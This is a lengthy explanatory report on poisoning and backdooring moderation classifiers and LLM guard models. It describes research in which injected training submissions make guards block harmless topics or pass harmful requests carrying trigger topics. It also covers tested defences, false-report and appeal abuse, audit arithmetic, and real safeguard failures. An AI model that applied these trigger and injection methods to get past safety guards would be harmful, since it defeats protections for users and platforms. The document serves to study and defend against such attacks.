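The attack on subjects was less consistent than the law result suggests. Across five subjects, the guard flagged an average of 78% of questions on the targeted subject and 4.7% of questions on other subjects, but it flagged only 47% when the target was high school biology. Poisoning aimed at econometrics also affected related subjects, including machine learning.

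Huang and colleagues had to choose the poisoned texts carefully to single out one product. When they used simple examples that mentioned ChatGPT, the guard also flagged 70% of messages about Claude, presumably because people ask both chatbots for similar things. They then added the name "ChatGPT" to messages from WildChat, the source of the harmless training examples. The training data then contained similar messages under both labels, differing mainly in whether they included the name. Clarke and colleagues found a related effect, in which clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones strengthened a backdoor.

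Poisoning aimed at ordinary messages in general had a smaller effect. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the guard flagged 39–50% of harmless messages in four collections, compared with 0.8–3.2% without poisoning. A vendor would soon notice that, but might take longer to notice a guard that blocks one subject or product.

Most of these results depend on the attacker taking control of the generator. When Huang and colleagues left out the injection and only put a product's name in the jailbreaks, the guard flagged only 6–9.5% of harmless messages about the product. A platform that trains directly on users' posts, without having a language model rewrite them first, would avoid the stronger form of the attack.

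### Why a missing topic becomes a sign of safety

Making the guard miss violations is harder for an outsider. An ordinary backdoor requires attaching a trigger to examples labelled "permitted", but everything an outsider submits to a rapid response system is labelled "unsafe". Huang and colleagues instead chose a topic as the trigger, removed it from harmless messages about that topic, and used the injection to add the edited messages to the unsafe training examples. The guard was then likely to pass a harmful request if the topic was added to it.

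On the gardening forum, for example, many permitted posts ask questions such as "How deep should I plant tulip bulbs?" The umbrella shop gets "How deep should I plant bulbs?" into the training data as a violation. The classifier now has two questions with opposite labels that differ only in the word "tulip". In the simple classifier that adds up weights, the question might then total 3 without "tulip" (a score of 0.95) and −3 with it (a score of 0.05), which gives "tulip" a weight of −6. An umbrella advert with a total of 4 scores 0.98, but adding "tulip" lowers the total to −2 and the score to 0.12. The shop can therefore lower an advert's score without getting any advert into the training data as "permitted".

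Without poisoning, the classifier doesn't need to treat "tulip" as a strong sign of safety, even though ordinary adverts rarely mention tulips, because it can already recognise adverts by their other features. The shop's edited questions have none of those features, so the classifier must rely on something else to separate them from permitted posts.

Huang and colleagues tested three topics, again with 1% poisoning:

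- **An AI image generator.** A phrase about the tool got 96% of harmful requests past the guard. A phrase about a different AI tool, which the poisoned data never mentioned, worked on 98%.
- **A request for human-sounding writing.** A short phrase got 73% of harmful requests through, and a longer paraphrase 98%.
- **Harry Potter.** References to the characters got 87% of harmful requests through, compared with 6% for a guard trained on clean data.

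The attack worked less well on jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests. The guard passed 55% of jailbreaks that a language model had rewritten around a Harry Potter theme, but only 15% of those that just had the characters' names inserted. The short phrase about writing style had no effect on jailbreaks written in code. The tests used 100 harmful requests and 150 jailbreaks of each type. The percentages count only the guard's verdicts, so the language model behind it might still have refused some of the requests it passed.

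The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the forum example is incomplete. At most three of the harmless training conversations mentioned Harry Potter, so the guard had very little contrast to learn from. Huang and colleagues suggest that the guard also relied on its base model, whose training data included many harmless texts mentioning the characters. They examined the poisoned guard's internal representations for the image-generator topic. Adding the trigger moved harmful requests towards the region for harmless ones, while adding random text of the same length did not. This is good evidence that the topic changed how the guard interpreted a request, but it doesn't show how the guard learned the association.

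The backdoor also worked when the researchers skipped the generator and put the edited messages straight into the training data for Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, which makes it closer in size to many platform classifiers. But on a platform, the attacker would still have to get someone to label harmless posts as violations.

### What the tested defences achieved

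Huang and colleagues first tried screening each submission with a small Gemini model before passing it to the generator. The screener missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly rejected 3.8% of ordinary jailbreaks. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to send about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through, and the rejected ones might reveal the attack. But the screener missed 24% of the poisoned submissions aimed at coding tasks.

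Cleaning the rejected submissions was difficult. The screener deleted the whole text in 35% of the cases it caught and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding every suspicious submission would be safer, but a poisoned submission can also contain a jailbreak that the service needs to learn about.

The second defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a language model given extra training to ignore injected instructions. The share of professional law questions wrongly flagged fell from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tested this defence only on the law attack and gave no figure for how well the resulting guard caught new jailbreaks.

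They used only fixed, handwritten injections and did not adapt them to either defence. They cite other research in which adaptive attacks succeeded against SecAlign and several detectors, and describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do. They also argue that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation, good performance on harmless requests and resistance to poisoning. The SecAlign result doesn't settle whether a system can combine all three, because a defence that stops one fixed attack could still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

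### False reports, appeals and reviewers' labels

The best-documented real attempts to poison a classifier through user feedback involve spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on experience of Google's defences to describe how advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how the false reports affected the trained filter, so they show that spammers tried to poison it but not whether they succeeded.

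Other evidence concerns individual decisions. Bursztein also describes 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking, which could harm the app without changing any classifier. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined abuse reports on Yahoo Answers, which human inspectors checked. People who reported a lot of content also had many reports upheld, so most users were evidently not abusing the system. However, a small coordinated group could file false reports without much effect on this site-wide correlation.

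A platform that uses reports directly as labels is easier to poison. *TrollSpot* (2018) trained a classifier to find misbehaving commenters and counted a comment as malicious only if it had more than a minimum number of reports, partly because people sometimes report a comment by accident. This minimum filters out isolated mistakes, but a group can exceed it by reporting the same comment. If the umbrella shop's friends all report harmless planting questions, they supply the false labels that the missing-topic attack needs.

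Two studies measured what happens to a trained model when its data sources conflict or are hostile, though neither reproduces false reporting on a platform. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) tested a system in which independently run social media servers help train one another's moderation classifiers. The classifiers got worse when servers with opposing policies worked together. The policies tested were unrealistically extreme, but the paper notes that a malicious server could cause the same harm on purpose. Such an attacker would have to run a server, which requires more access than an ordinary account gives.

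The other study involves ordinary users, but it tested chatbots rather than moderation classifiers. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, retrained chatbots on recent conversations, including some with automated accounts posing as users. These accounts made the chatbots more toxic, even though the attacker controlled only one side of each conversation. Backdoors were harder to plant than they usually are in classifiers. Weeks and colleagues also tried using toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, to remove toxic messages from the training data, but attackers could get past these filters by altering the text, so evading a classifier can also help someone poison a model.

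The experiments in the previous section showed that false labels affect a classifier, but the researchers changed those labels themselves. An outsider has to lead a reviewer into a mistake, perhaps by disguising a violation so well that the reviewer marks it as permitted. If a platform lets communities correct the classifier, an outsider could also submit false corrections. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), a Reddit moderator suggested allowing community corrections but worried about "bad actors intentionally providing it bad data". Her remark, made in a group discussion with other moderators, describes a plausible risk but is not evidence of an effect on a trained model.

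Appeals can turn a correct label into a wrong one. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, warns that unlimited appeals make a platform more likely to restore violations by mistake. If each appeal of a violating post independently had a 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, someone who could appeal ten times would get the post restored about 40% of the time. The guide says deliberate rule-breakers are unlikely to appeal. They might have more reason to appeal if the platform trained its classifier on the outcomes, since one restored post could then help other violating posts get past the classifier.

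User reports can distort a classifier even when nobody intends it. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues that children report grooming only if they are mature enough to see the value of reporting and are not under the offender's influence. A classifier trained on their reports would learn mostly from cases where the child recognised the danger. If its performance falls after retraining, a change in who reports could be the cause, so the platform shouldn't assume an attack.

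### What safer retraining gives up

Retraining more slowly leaves more time to examine the new data, but it also leaves known gaps open for longer. If the rates in Anthropic's test held on a live service, the old classifier would let through about 105 more of every 1,000 attacks until it was replaced. A few hours of checking may add little to the delay, because deployment can take days, even though Anthropic needs only 30–40 minutes to train a classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. Waiting for more clean data to dilute the poison would probably help less, because Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference to simple backdoors.

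How much delay a service can accept depends on the harm each missed attack does. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response best suited to cases where each failure does little damage, because the service has to observe an attack before it can learn from it. A forum can tolerate a few more umbrella adverts. A guard meant to prevent help with weapons can accept less delay, but its vendor also has more to lose from a backdoor.

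Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each further example less weight, to make it harder for a few people to supply much of the training data. Attackers can respond by using more accounts, which he reports are for sale on black markets, and someone who needs only 18 submissions would not need many of them. A strict cap would also discard useful data from skilled volunteers. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran, 339 people got past its classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, and theirs were probably the most useful attacks to train on.

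A vendor using rapid response could also check whether each generated example asks for something harmful. This addresses both of Huang and colleagues' attacks, because the poisoned examples are harmless messages labelled "unsafe". They suggest such a filter but did not test it. It would sometimes remove real attacks that conceal their purpose, since the language model they used as a checker failed to recognise 10% of the ordinary jailbreaks as harmful.

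A held-out test set gives the vendor a fixed standard that users can't influence. Bursztein recommends a carefully chosen collection of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before release. Such a collection would expose poisoning that affects ordinary messages in general, but it could easily miss a narrow attack. If 10 of 1,000 harmless test messages were about law, blocking nearly all 10 would raise the overall rate of wrongful flags by only about one percentage point. Retraining can cause larger changes without any attacker. In Anthropic's rapid response test, the rate of wrongful flags on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

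The vendor can make narrow attacks easier to find by reporting results separately for each subject, format and well-known product, though this requires more test messages and more time to investigate chance variations. Bursztein also suggests running the old and new classifiers side by side on the same live traffic before switching to the new one. This would probably reveal a classifier that had started to block every mention of ChatGPT, because many users mention it. It would be much less likely to reveal a missing-topic backdoor, because the two classifiers may agree on all the traffic until someone adds the topic to a harmful request. Running both also takes extra computing and delays the update, and people still have to decide which classifier was right when the two disagree.

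## What happens to policy enforcement when a classifier has a backdoor?

A backdoor makes a platform enforce its rules selectively. Depending on the backdoor's design, the classifier may allow violations from people who use the trigger, whether knowingly or by accident, block permitted posts, or treat some groups more harshly than others. No backdoor in a platform's classifier is publicly known, so these consequences are inferences from experiments and from how moderation systems work. The closest evidence from live services comes from filters that failed for other reasons.

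### Exemptions, deliberate and accidental

On the gardening forum, the umbrella shop's adverts stay up if they contain the trigger phrase "greetings from Oslo", while a rival's otherwise identical adverts come down. The written rule hasn't changed, and the forum treats almost everyone else as it did before. A network of scammers or harassers could use a trigger the same way on a large platform. The platform's other checks would still work, so perceptual hashing could still catch a copy of a banned image, and a moderator who came across the post could still remove it.

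A trigger can also be something that people mention often. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, references to Harry Potter got most harmful requests past a poisoned guard model. If a platform's classifier had a backdoor like that, it might miss a threat that a fan made in a post about the books, even if the fan didn't know about the backdoor. Suppose the trigger is the name of a football club that appears in 2% of violating posts. On a platform with 10,000 violations a day, about 200 would pass each day even if the attacker posted nothing.

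Accidental use makes a backdoor easier to find, because the missed posts come from unrelated people and break many different rules. If the platform calculated recall by subject, it would find that it caught almost no violations mentioning the club. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to choose a rare trigger and tell few people about it.

### Permitted posts that disappear

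A backdoor can also make a platform block permitted posts that contain, for example, a protest slogan. Huang and colleagues' poisoned guard models similarly blocked harmless questions.

YouTube's comment filter once behaved similarly. From at least October 2019, it automatically deleted comments containing either of two derogatory Chinese terms for people associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Deletion Of Comments Criticizing Chinese Government Was A Contextual Error, YouTube Says* (Hale, 2020). English translations and versions in Roman letters reportedly stayed up. YouTube blamed an error in its enforcement systems and denied that mass flagging had contributed, but it didn't explain how the terms had got into the system. Users complained in YouTube's forums for about seven months before it announced a fix.

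Meta reacted much faster in October 2026, after its automated protections took down the Instagram account of the protest movement No Kings just before a day of action. Users suspected political censorship. The next day, a spokesperson acknowledged the mistake and explained that an AI tool had been reading posts so quickly that the account resembled a bot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*). Prominent victims can evidently get a wrongful takedown explained quickly, but people who lose a single comment may wait much longer.

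A backdoor could also affect one group more than others, for instance if the trigger is a word that its members use often. The poisoning attack by Liang and colleagues changed both how evenly classifiers caught real abuse across the two groups and how often they flagged each group's posts. For the fairness-trained classifier, the gap in recall between the groups grew from 1.5 to 11.9 percentage points on comments and from 10.1 to 16.5 on tweets. The researchers report only the size of the gap, so it's unclear which group's abuse the classifier missed more often.

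A platform might not recognise such a gap as the result of an attack. Liang and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers are more likely to flag tweets in African American English as abusive. A moderation team that already knew about this bias could easily mistake the effect of poisoning for that bias.

### Why complaints and human review may not help

If a platform wrongly removes a post, the user who posted it usually notices and has a reason to appeal. A user whose violating post stays up has no reason to complain, and the people it harms may never see it. Others can report the post only if they find it, and a person may never review the report.

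The Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust. Users had reported the post six times. Human reviewers assessed two of the reports and wrongly left the post up both times. Software closed other reports under a policy Meta introduced in 2020 to reduce reviewers' workload during the pandemic. It also closed an appeal that a user filed in May 2023, so the user turned to the Board. When the Board asked how effectively Meta's systems removed Holocaust denial, Meta could not provide data, according to The Hill's *Meta urged to better track enforcement of Holocaust denial content*.

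A backdoor in a classifier can keep posts that violate policy from reaching human reviewers. In a system where people review only adverts that score between two thresholds, a trigger that lowers an advert's score from 0.98 to 0.02 causes software to approve it automatically, however many reviewers the platform employs. If the same classifier also ranks user reports, the advert goes to the bottom of that queue. Reviewers can catch posts containing the trigger only if the posts they see are selected in some other way, such as by a random draw, a different model, or a rule that sends every repeatedly reported post to a person.

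Fewer people at Meta may now be in a position to notice a backdoor. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), employees describe teams reduced to two-thirds or half of their former size as AI systems take over the work. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and find 10% more violations. Both figures could be accurate for a classifier with a backdoor, because a few hundred posts containing the trigger barely affect an average over millions.

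### What an audit would find

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 violating posts a day and its classifier has 95% recall. It catches 9,500 and misses 500. If 200 of the 10,000 contain the backdoor's trigger, the classifier misses all 200 but still catches 95% of the other 9,800, or 9,310. Overall recall falls only to 93.1%, but the number of violations left up rises 38%, from 500 to 690. The platform can't see this increase unless people search for missed violations.

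Removals fall by only 2%, which could easily be due to chance or better behaviour by users. Faults that cause too many removals are easier to spot in published figures. Social Media Today reported that Instagram's removals under its dangerous-organisations policy rose in early 2025, and that Meta attributed the increase to a bug.

If auditors check 5,000 random posts a day, they sample one post in every 2,000. They see an average of 0.1 triggered posts a day, and none on nine days out of ten. They find about five violations of any kind each day, including those the classifier caught. They would need about 1,100 violations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 93.1% recall from a known baseline of 95%, and collecting that many would take more than seven months.

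Comparing the missed posts could reveal the backdoor sooner. After a month, the auditors would have collected about ten missed violations, about three of them containing the trigger. Someone might notice a strange phrase that occurred three times, but would be less likely to notice a common subject.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding the backdoor by choosing posts in other ways, but whether this helps depends on how people use the trigger. The table shows what an audit of 5,000 posts would contain under invented assumptions.

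| How auditors choose the posts | Assumption | Triggered posts expected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 0.1 |
| In proportion to views | Triggered posts get 50 times the average number of views | 5 |
| In proportion to views | They get a tenth of the average | 0.01 |
| From user reports | Users report 20,000 posts, 20 of them triggered | 5 |
| From user reports | Nobody reports triggered posts | 0 |
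| By severity, using the compromised classifier's highest scores | The trigger lowers scores to near zero | 0 |
| By severity, using an independent model | The model selects 50,000 posts, 100 of them triggered | 10 |

Meta estimates prevalence from samples of views, according to its *Corrections and adjustments* (2024). This method suits scams or propaganda that reach a large audience, but it would probably miss threats sent to one person or abuse shared in a small group, where a few views can do serious harm.

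User reports help when a post reaches people who object to it, but much less when everyone who sees it wants it there. Sampling by severity directs attention to the worst harms, but only if the measure of severity doesn't come from the classifier under suspicion. A platform could combine several samples, keeping the random one because only that one estimates overall recall without further adjustment.

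The backdoor would be easier to detect if the trigger became widely known. If 2,000 of the 10,000 violating posts used it, recall would fall to 76%, and a random audit would include an average of one post a day with the trigger.

### Real filters that failed unnoticed

In spring 2023, Twitter was failing to block some images that organisations had already identified as child sexual abuse material. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* describes how researchers ran PhotoDNA on Twitter posts and found matches on public profiles. Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* reports that they detected more than 40 known images in about 100,000 tweets between 12 March and 20 May. Twitter fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

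Outsiders could find this failure because they had their own copy of the matching tool and a list of images that Twitter should have blocked. They would have no such list for a backdoor, since only the attacker knows the trigger.

A larger failure at Facebook also took months to fix. Its News Feed is supposed to show debunked misinformation and other borderline posts to fewer people. From October 2021 to March 2022, a bug interfered with this in as much as half of all News Feed views, and views of debunked misinformation rose by up to 30%, as Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* reports from an internal memo obtained by The Verge. The bug dated from 2019, but Facebook first noticed its impact in October 2021, according to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022). The fix took six months, according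 to Carpenter (2022) in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*. The system ranked posts and didn't remove them, but the case shows that a failure can last for months even when its effect is visible, and a backdoor that let through 200 posts a day would cause no comparable surge.

A failure at Anthropic looked more like a backdoor, because a hidden signal disabled a safeguard for some traffic and left it working for the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off the guard models that block help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged messages,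 so reviewers received none.

The signal was a software setting rather than a phrase in a message, and no attacker had planted it. Contractors got the exemption automatically, whether or not they knew about it. Anthropic wrote that finding this problem made it more likely that similar ones remained undiscovered. The same is true of public cases in general, since they include only the failures that somebody found.

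### How one compromised classifier affects others

A platform that trains its next classifier on the current one's verdicts can pass on the backdoor, even if the attacker lost access to the training data long ago. In the example, the classifier marks 200 triggered violations a day as permitted. If the platform adds a random 1% of all verdicts to its training data, about two of these mislabeled violations are added each day. After 16 days the training data would contain about 32, the same number of examples that planted a backdoor in Bowers and colleagues' guard models.

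This is plausible but unproven, because 16 days of these verdicts would be 1.6 million examples, far more than Bowers and colleagues tested. A platform can reduce the risk by training only on labels from people who judged the posts themselves. The new classifier may still have the backdoor, though, if its training starts from the old one's weights.

Stored moderation decisions have spread mistakes. In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* case (2022), Meta mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of banned images, although its procedure required two reviewers to agree. Software then removed copies from Facebook, including one that a user had posted 16 months earlier. Users appealed 215 removals and won 210 of the appeals. This triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's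 attention.

Meta's banks can also store permitted images, which software then ignores. If a classifier's mistake put a violating image into such a bank, every matching copy could pass. Users would have no removals to appeal, so an alert based on successful appeals would never go off.

A backdoor in a vendor's classifier could reach every platform that uses it. An attacker might test the trigger on a small, lightly monitored service before using it on a large one. Setting a different threshold would hardly protect a buyer if the trigger lowered scores to near zero. Two buyers could not find the problem by comparing verdicts, since their copies would make the same mistake. Further training by a buyer might weaken the backdoor, but experiments on this have had mixed results. Sharing a classifier also has a benefit, since one buyer's discovery can protect all the others if the vendor tells them.

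### Responding to a discovered backdoor

The platform first has to stop relying on the compromised classifier. A rule that blocks the known trigger is quick to add, but related phrases may still activate the backdoor, as they did in some of Huang and colleagues' tests. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version predates the poisoning. A classifier that other people trained on separate data would be safer, even if it made more ordinary mistakes for a while. The platform should keep copies of the compromised classifier and its training data because investigators will need them.

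The next task is to rescan past content. If the backdoor was active for 180 days, the platform in the example has 1.8 billion posts to check, including 36,000 triggered violations. A replacement classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of permitted posts would produce about 1.8 million false alarms. Searching for the known trigger first would give a much shorter list of posts to review, and a slower scan could then look for variants. If the backdoor had instead blocked permitted posts, the platform would need to restore them and cancel any penalties, as Meta did for users who had shared the cartoon.

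After Anthropic discovered its gap, it had to rescan the raw transcripts because the setting had turned off logging. According to The Next Web, a language model checked every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is less reassuring if the scanning model missed many dangerous exchanges.

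Tracing the poisoned examples may show who supplied them and which other classifiers learned from them. The search should include any classifier trained on the backdoored classifier's verdicts and any image bank filled using those verdicts. Deleting the examples protects future training but doesn't remove the backdoor from classifiers that have already learned it.

A vendor also has to tell its customers that the classifier is compromised so they can replace it. Regulators and affected users need to know what failed and for how long. The timing is difficult because a public notice that includes the trigger would let anyone use it against platforms still running the classifier. Anthropic disclosed its gap in August 2026, four months after closing it, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem.

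Finally, the platform should correct any figures it published while the backdoor was active. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* describes a process to investigate errors in released data, fix them and update the reports. For example, Meta raised its estimate for violent and graphic content on Facebook during one quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% of views to about 0.07%. Anthropic likewise revised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

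Some enforcement figures can't be corrected later. One Facebook system failed to record certain removals if nobody had tried to view the post within seven days, and Meta said in 2019 that it couldn't calculate how many were missing. A rescan can also make a platform's record look better than it was. If Meta rescanned old posts and found thousands of violations that users hadn't reported, the share of violations it finds before users report them could rise in the same quarter it discovered it had missed them.

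## What does a missed violation cost, and can a stricter threshold prevent it?

A missed umbrella advert annoys the gardening forum's readers for a few seconds, while a missed video of a killing can spread faster than a platform can take it down. Platforms can use a short formula to find the best threshold for a classifier, given the harm of a miss and the harm of a wrongful flag. But the formula works only if the classifier's scores are accurate, and evasion attacks and backdoors make those scores wrong.

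### Who pays for a miss

A missed violation usually harms the person whom the post targets or shows the most. A platform that takes down an intimate photo can't delete the copies strangers have saved. Harm can also move offline. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from a network of digital-rights groups, argues that Meta's past moderation failures in the Global South let online abuse turn into offline persecution.

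When moderation misses a scam advert, people who see it may lose money. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU and put users at risk of severe financial losses. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

When users report a missed post, a reviewer may have to look at it. EFF, a US digital-rights group, describes reviewers who look at horrific material, often for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. A stricter threshold can add to their work, because someone may have to check the extra posts it wrongly flags.

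The platform pays for staff, loses advertising revenue and sometimes pays fines. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had documented slurs on the platform, and claimed the group had cost it tens of millions of dollars by driving advertisers away. A court dismissed the suit the next year, as APC recounts, so the figure is only X's claim. A platform that bought its classifier may recover part of its loss from the vendor if their contract allows it. A platform that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm of a missed violation, since other people bear much of it.

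### How one missed video became 1.5 million copies

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. Within days, two executives published the company's figures in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019).

Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. Rosen explained that a classifier needs many thousands of examples of a kind of content, and that events like this are rare. This first miss was an ordinary error that involved no attack on the classifiers.

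No viewer reported the video while it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook did not fast-track it, because reports on recently ended broadcasts were fast-tracked only if they were for suicide. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then people had viewed it about 4,000 times, including fewer than 200 times during the broadcast.

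That was too late to contain it, because a user of the forum 8chan had already linked to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they got online. Together, that is roughly 375 copies for every view of the original. About one in five of the copies Facebook found had got past its upload filter, and the true share was higher if it missed others. Neither statement gives the number of people who watched the copies.

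Facebook had hashed the original so that its software could recognise similar videos, but it later found more than 800 visually distinct variants. Rosen describes a core group who kept re-editing the video to defeat detection. Many other people defeated it by accident, such as by filming a television or recording their screens. Facebook added audio matching, which could recognise the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much to match. It also shared the variants with other companies through an industry database.

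A crude model shows why the video kept circulating. Suppose each copy that gets online prompts r new uploads, and the platform misses a share m of them. The number of new copies online then grows each round if r × m is greater than 1. If the platform misses a fifth of uploads, this happens when each copy prompts more than five new ones. The platform can lower m by matching copies better and r by removing them faster.

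### A rule for setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that a post is a violation, C_FP the cost of a wrongful flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

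If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the best threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a 5% chance of being a violation. On average, flagging them all produces 950 wrongful flags, while passing them all produces 50 misses, which are as bad as 50 × 19 = 950 wrongful flags.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a mistaken flag to the cost of a miss, and that ratio depends on what the platform does after a flag. Suppose a miss still costs 19. If a flag only sends the post to a reviewer, and a mistaken flag costs 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.005. If a flag deletes the user's account, and a mistaken flag costs 100, the threshold rises to 0.84. A platform can therefore need several thresholds for the same classifier, as in the two-threshold design that Muric and Minton analysed.

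The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the posts scoring 0.05 are violations. It also treats each decision separately, which is unrealistic when reviewers are overloaded. Rosen warned that if Facebook's systems flagged thousands of live-streamed video games as possible attacks, reviewers could miss a real one. A wrongful flag can then cause a missed violation as well as annoy a user.

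### What a stricter threshold does against an attack

A stricter threshold is a lower one, so the classifier needs less evidence to flag a post. The platform in the earlier backdoor example receives 10 million posts a day. Of these, 10,000 are violations, and 200 of the violations contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger lowers the score of each of those 200 posts to 0.001. The figures in the table are invented, but they are consistent with calibrated scores for the ordinary posts. A wrongful flag counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 19.

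| Threshold | Ordinary violations missed (of 9,800) | Triggered violations missed (of 200) | Wrongful flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 490 | 200 | 10,000 | 23,110 |
| 0.01 | 290 | 200 | 19,800 | 29,110 |
| 0.0009 | 140 | 0 | 69,650 | 72,310 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 nearly doubles the wrongful flags. It catches 200 more ordinary violations but none of the triggered ones. A threshold of 0.0009 would catch the triggered ones too, with seven times as many wrongful flags as at 0.05, but it would stop working if the attacker planted a backdoor that pushed scores even lower. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a wrongful flag, instead of 19 times, the platform would be right to choose 0.01, but the benefit would still come entirely from ordinary violations.

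The rule fails here because p is wrong. Nearly every post with the trigger may be a violation, yet the classifier puts the probability at 0.1%. A routine calibration check might not expose the error. In this example, about 50,000 posts score between 0.0009 and 0.01, and the triggered posts raise the share of violations in that group from 0.3% to 0.7%. Someone who checked 1,000 posts from the group would find about seven violations instead of the three expected from the scores, and might attribute the difference to chance.

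A stricter threshold helps against weaker attacks. The umbrella advert scored 0.27 with "serves four" added and 0.12 with "tulip" added, so a threshold of 0.05 would catch both versions. Adding "Greetings from Oslo" lowered the score to about 0.02, which would get the advert past a threshold of 0.05 but not one of 0.01. Ordinary misses can also score just below the threshold. Singh and colleagues found 36 missed violations on Bluesky. A low enough threshold would have caught 22 of them, but not the other 14, which no rule covered.

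A platform facing a strong attack needs evidence that the attacker has left unaltered. Audio matching could catch re-edited copies of the Christchurch video because many kept the original soundtrack. User reports and a second classifier trained on separate data can also provide such evidence.

### Why the average miss is a poor guide

Suppose 999 of a platform's last 1,000 misses each did 1 unit of harm, and the other did 10,000. The average is about 11, so if a wrongful flag does 1 unit of harm, the rule gives a threshold of about 0.08. That is too strict for the 999 minor posts, whose threshold should be 0.5, and far too lenient for the severe one, whose threshold should be 0.0001. A classifier that caught all the minor posts and missed only the severe one would have 99.9% recall on this set but would prevent only 9% of the harm.

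Platforms can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each policy, so that they act on a possible threat at a much lower score than on a possible advert. But they can't always tell in advance which post will do the most damage. The Christchurch broadcast had so few live viewers that a system estimating harm from audience size would have ranked it low.

Attackers make past averages even less reliable. Ordinary misses are accidents, but someone who has put effort into planting a backdoor will probably save it for content that matters to them, such as a profitable scam or a campaign against a particular person. The 200 triggered posts in the example could easily do more harm than the 490 ordinary misses.

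### What the law charges for a miss

A platform isn't normally liable for an illegal post its classifier missed, but it can be if it ignores a clear report about the post. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that under the EU's earlier e-commerce directive, a platform was not liable for a user's illegal post if it didn't know about the post, or if it acted quickly once it did. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, preserves that directive's key ideas and legal structures, according to Keller and Barata in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

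The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 also sets a deadline that runs from a report. It covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including ones made with AI. A platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a platform that fails to comply, even over one image. An altered copy is not identical, so the victim may have to find it and send another request.

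For most other content, Section 230, a 1996 US provision, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. It also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so US law often imposes little liability for either missing a violation or removing acceptable content. Because the protection covers content that someone else provided, it is a much less certain defence for a company whose guard model misses something its own chatbot wrote.

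EU and UK regulators can impose much larger penalties, but mainly for failures of a whole system. Under Article 74 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for intentional or negligent breaches. *Article 52* sets the same ceiling for fines by member states. Regulators can also impose daily penalties to enforce a decision. In Belgium, the maximum is 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the ceilings are €600 million and about €1.4 million a day.

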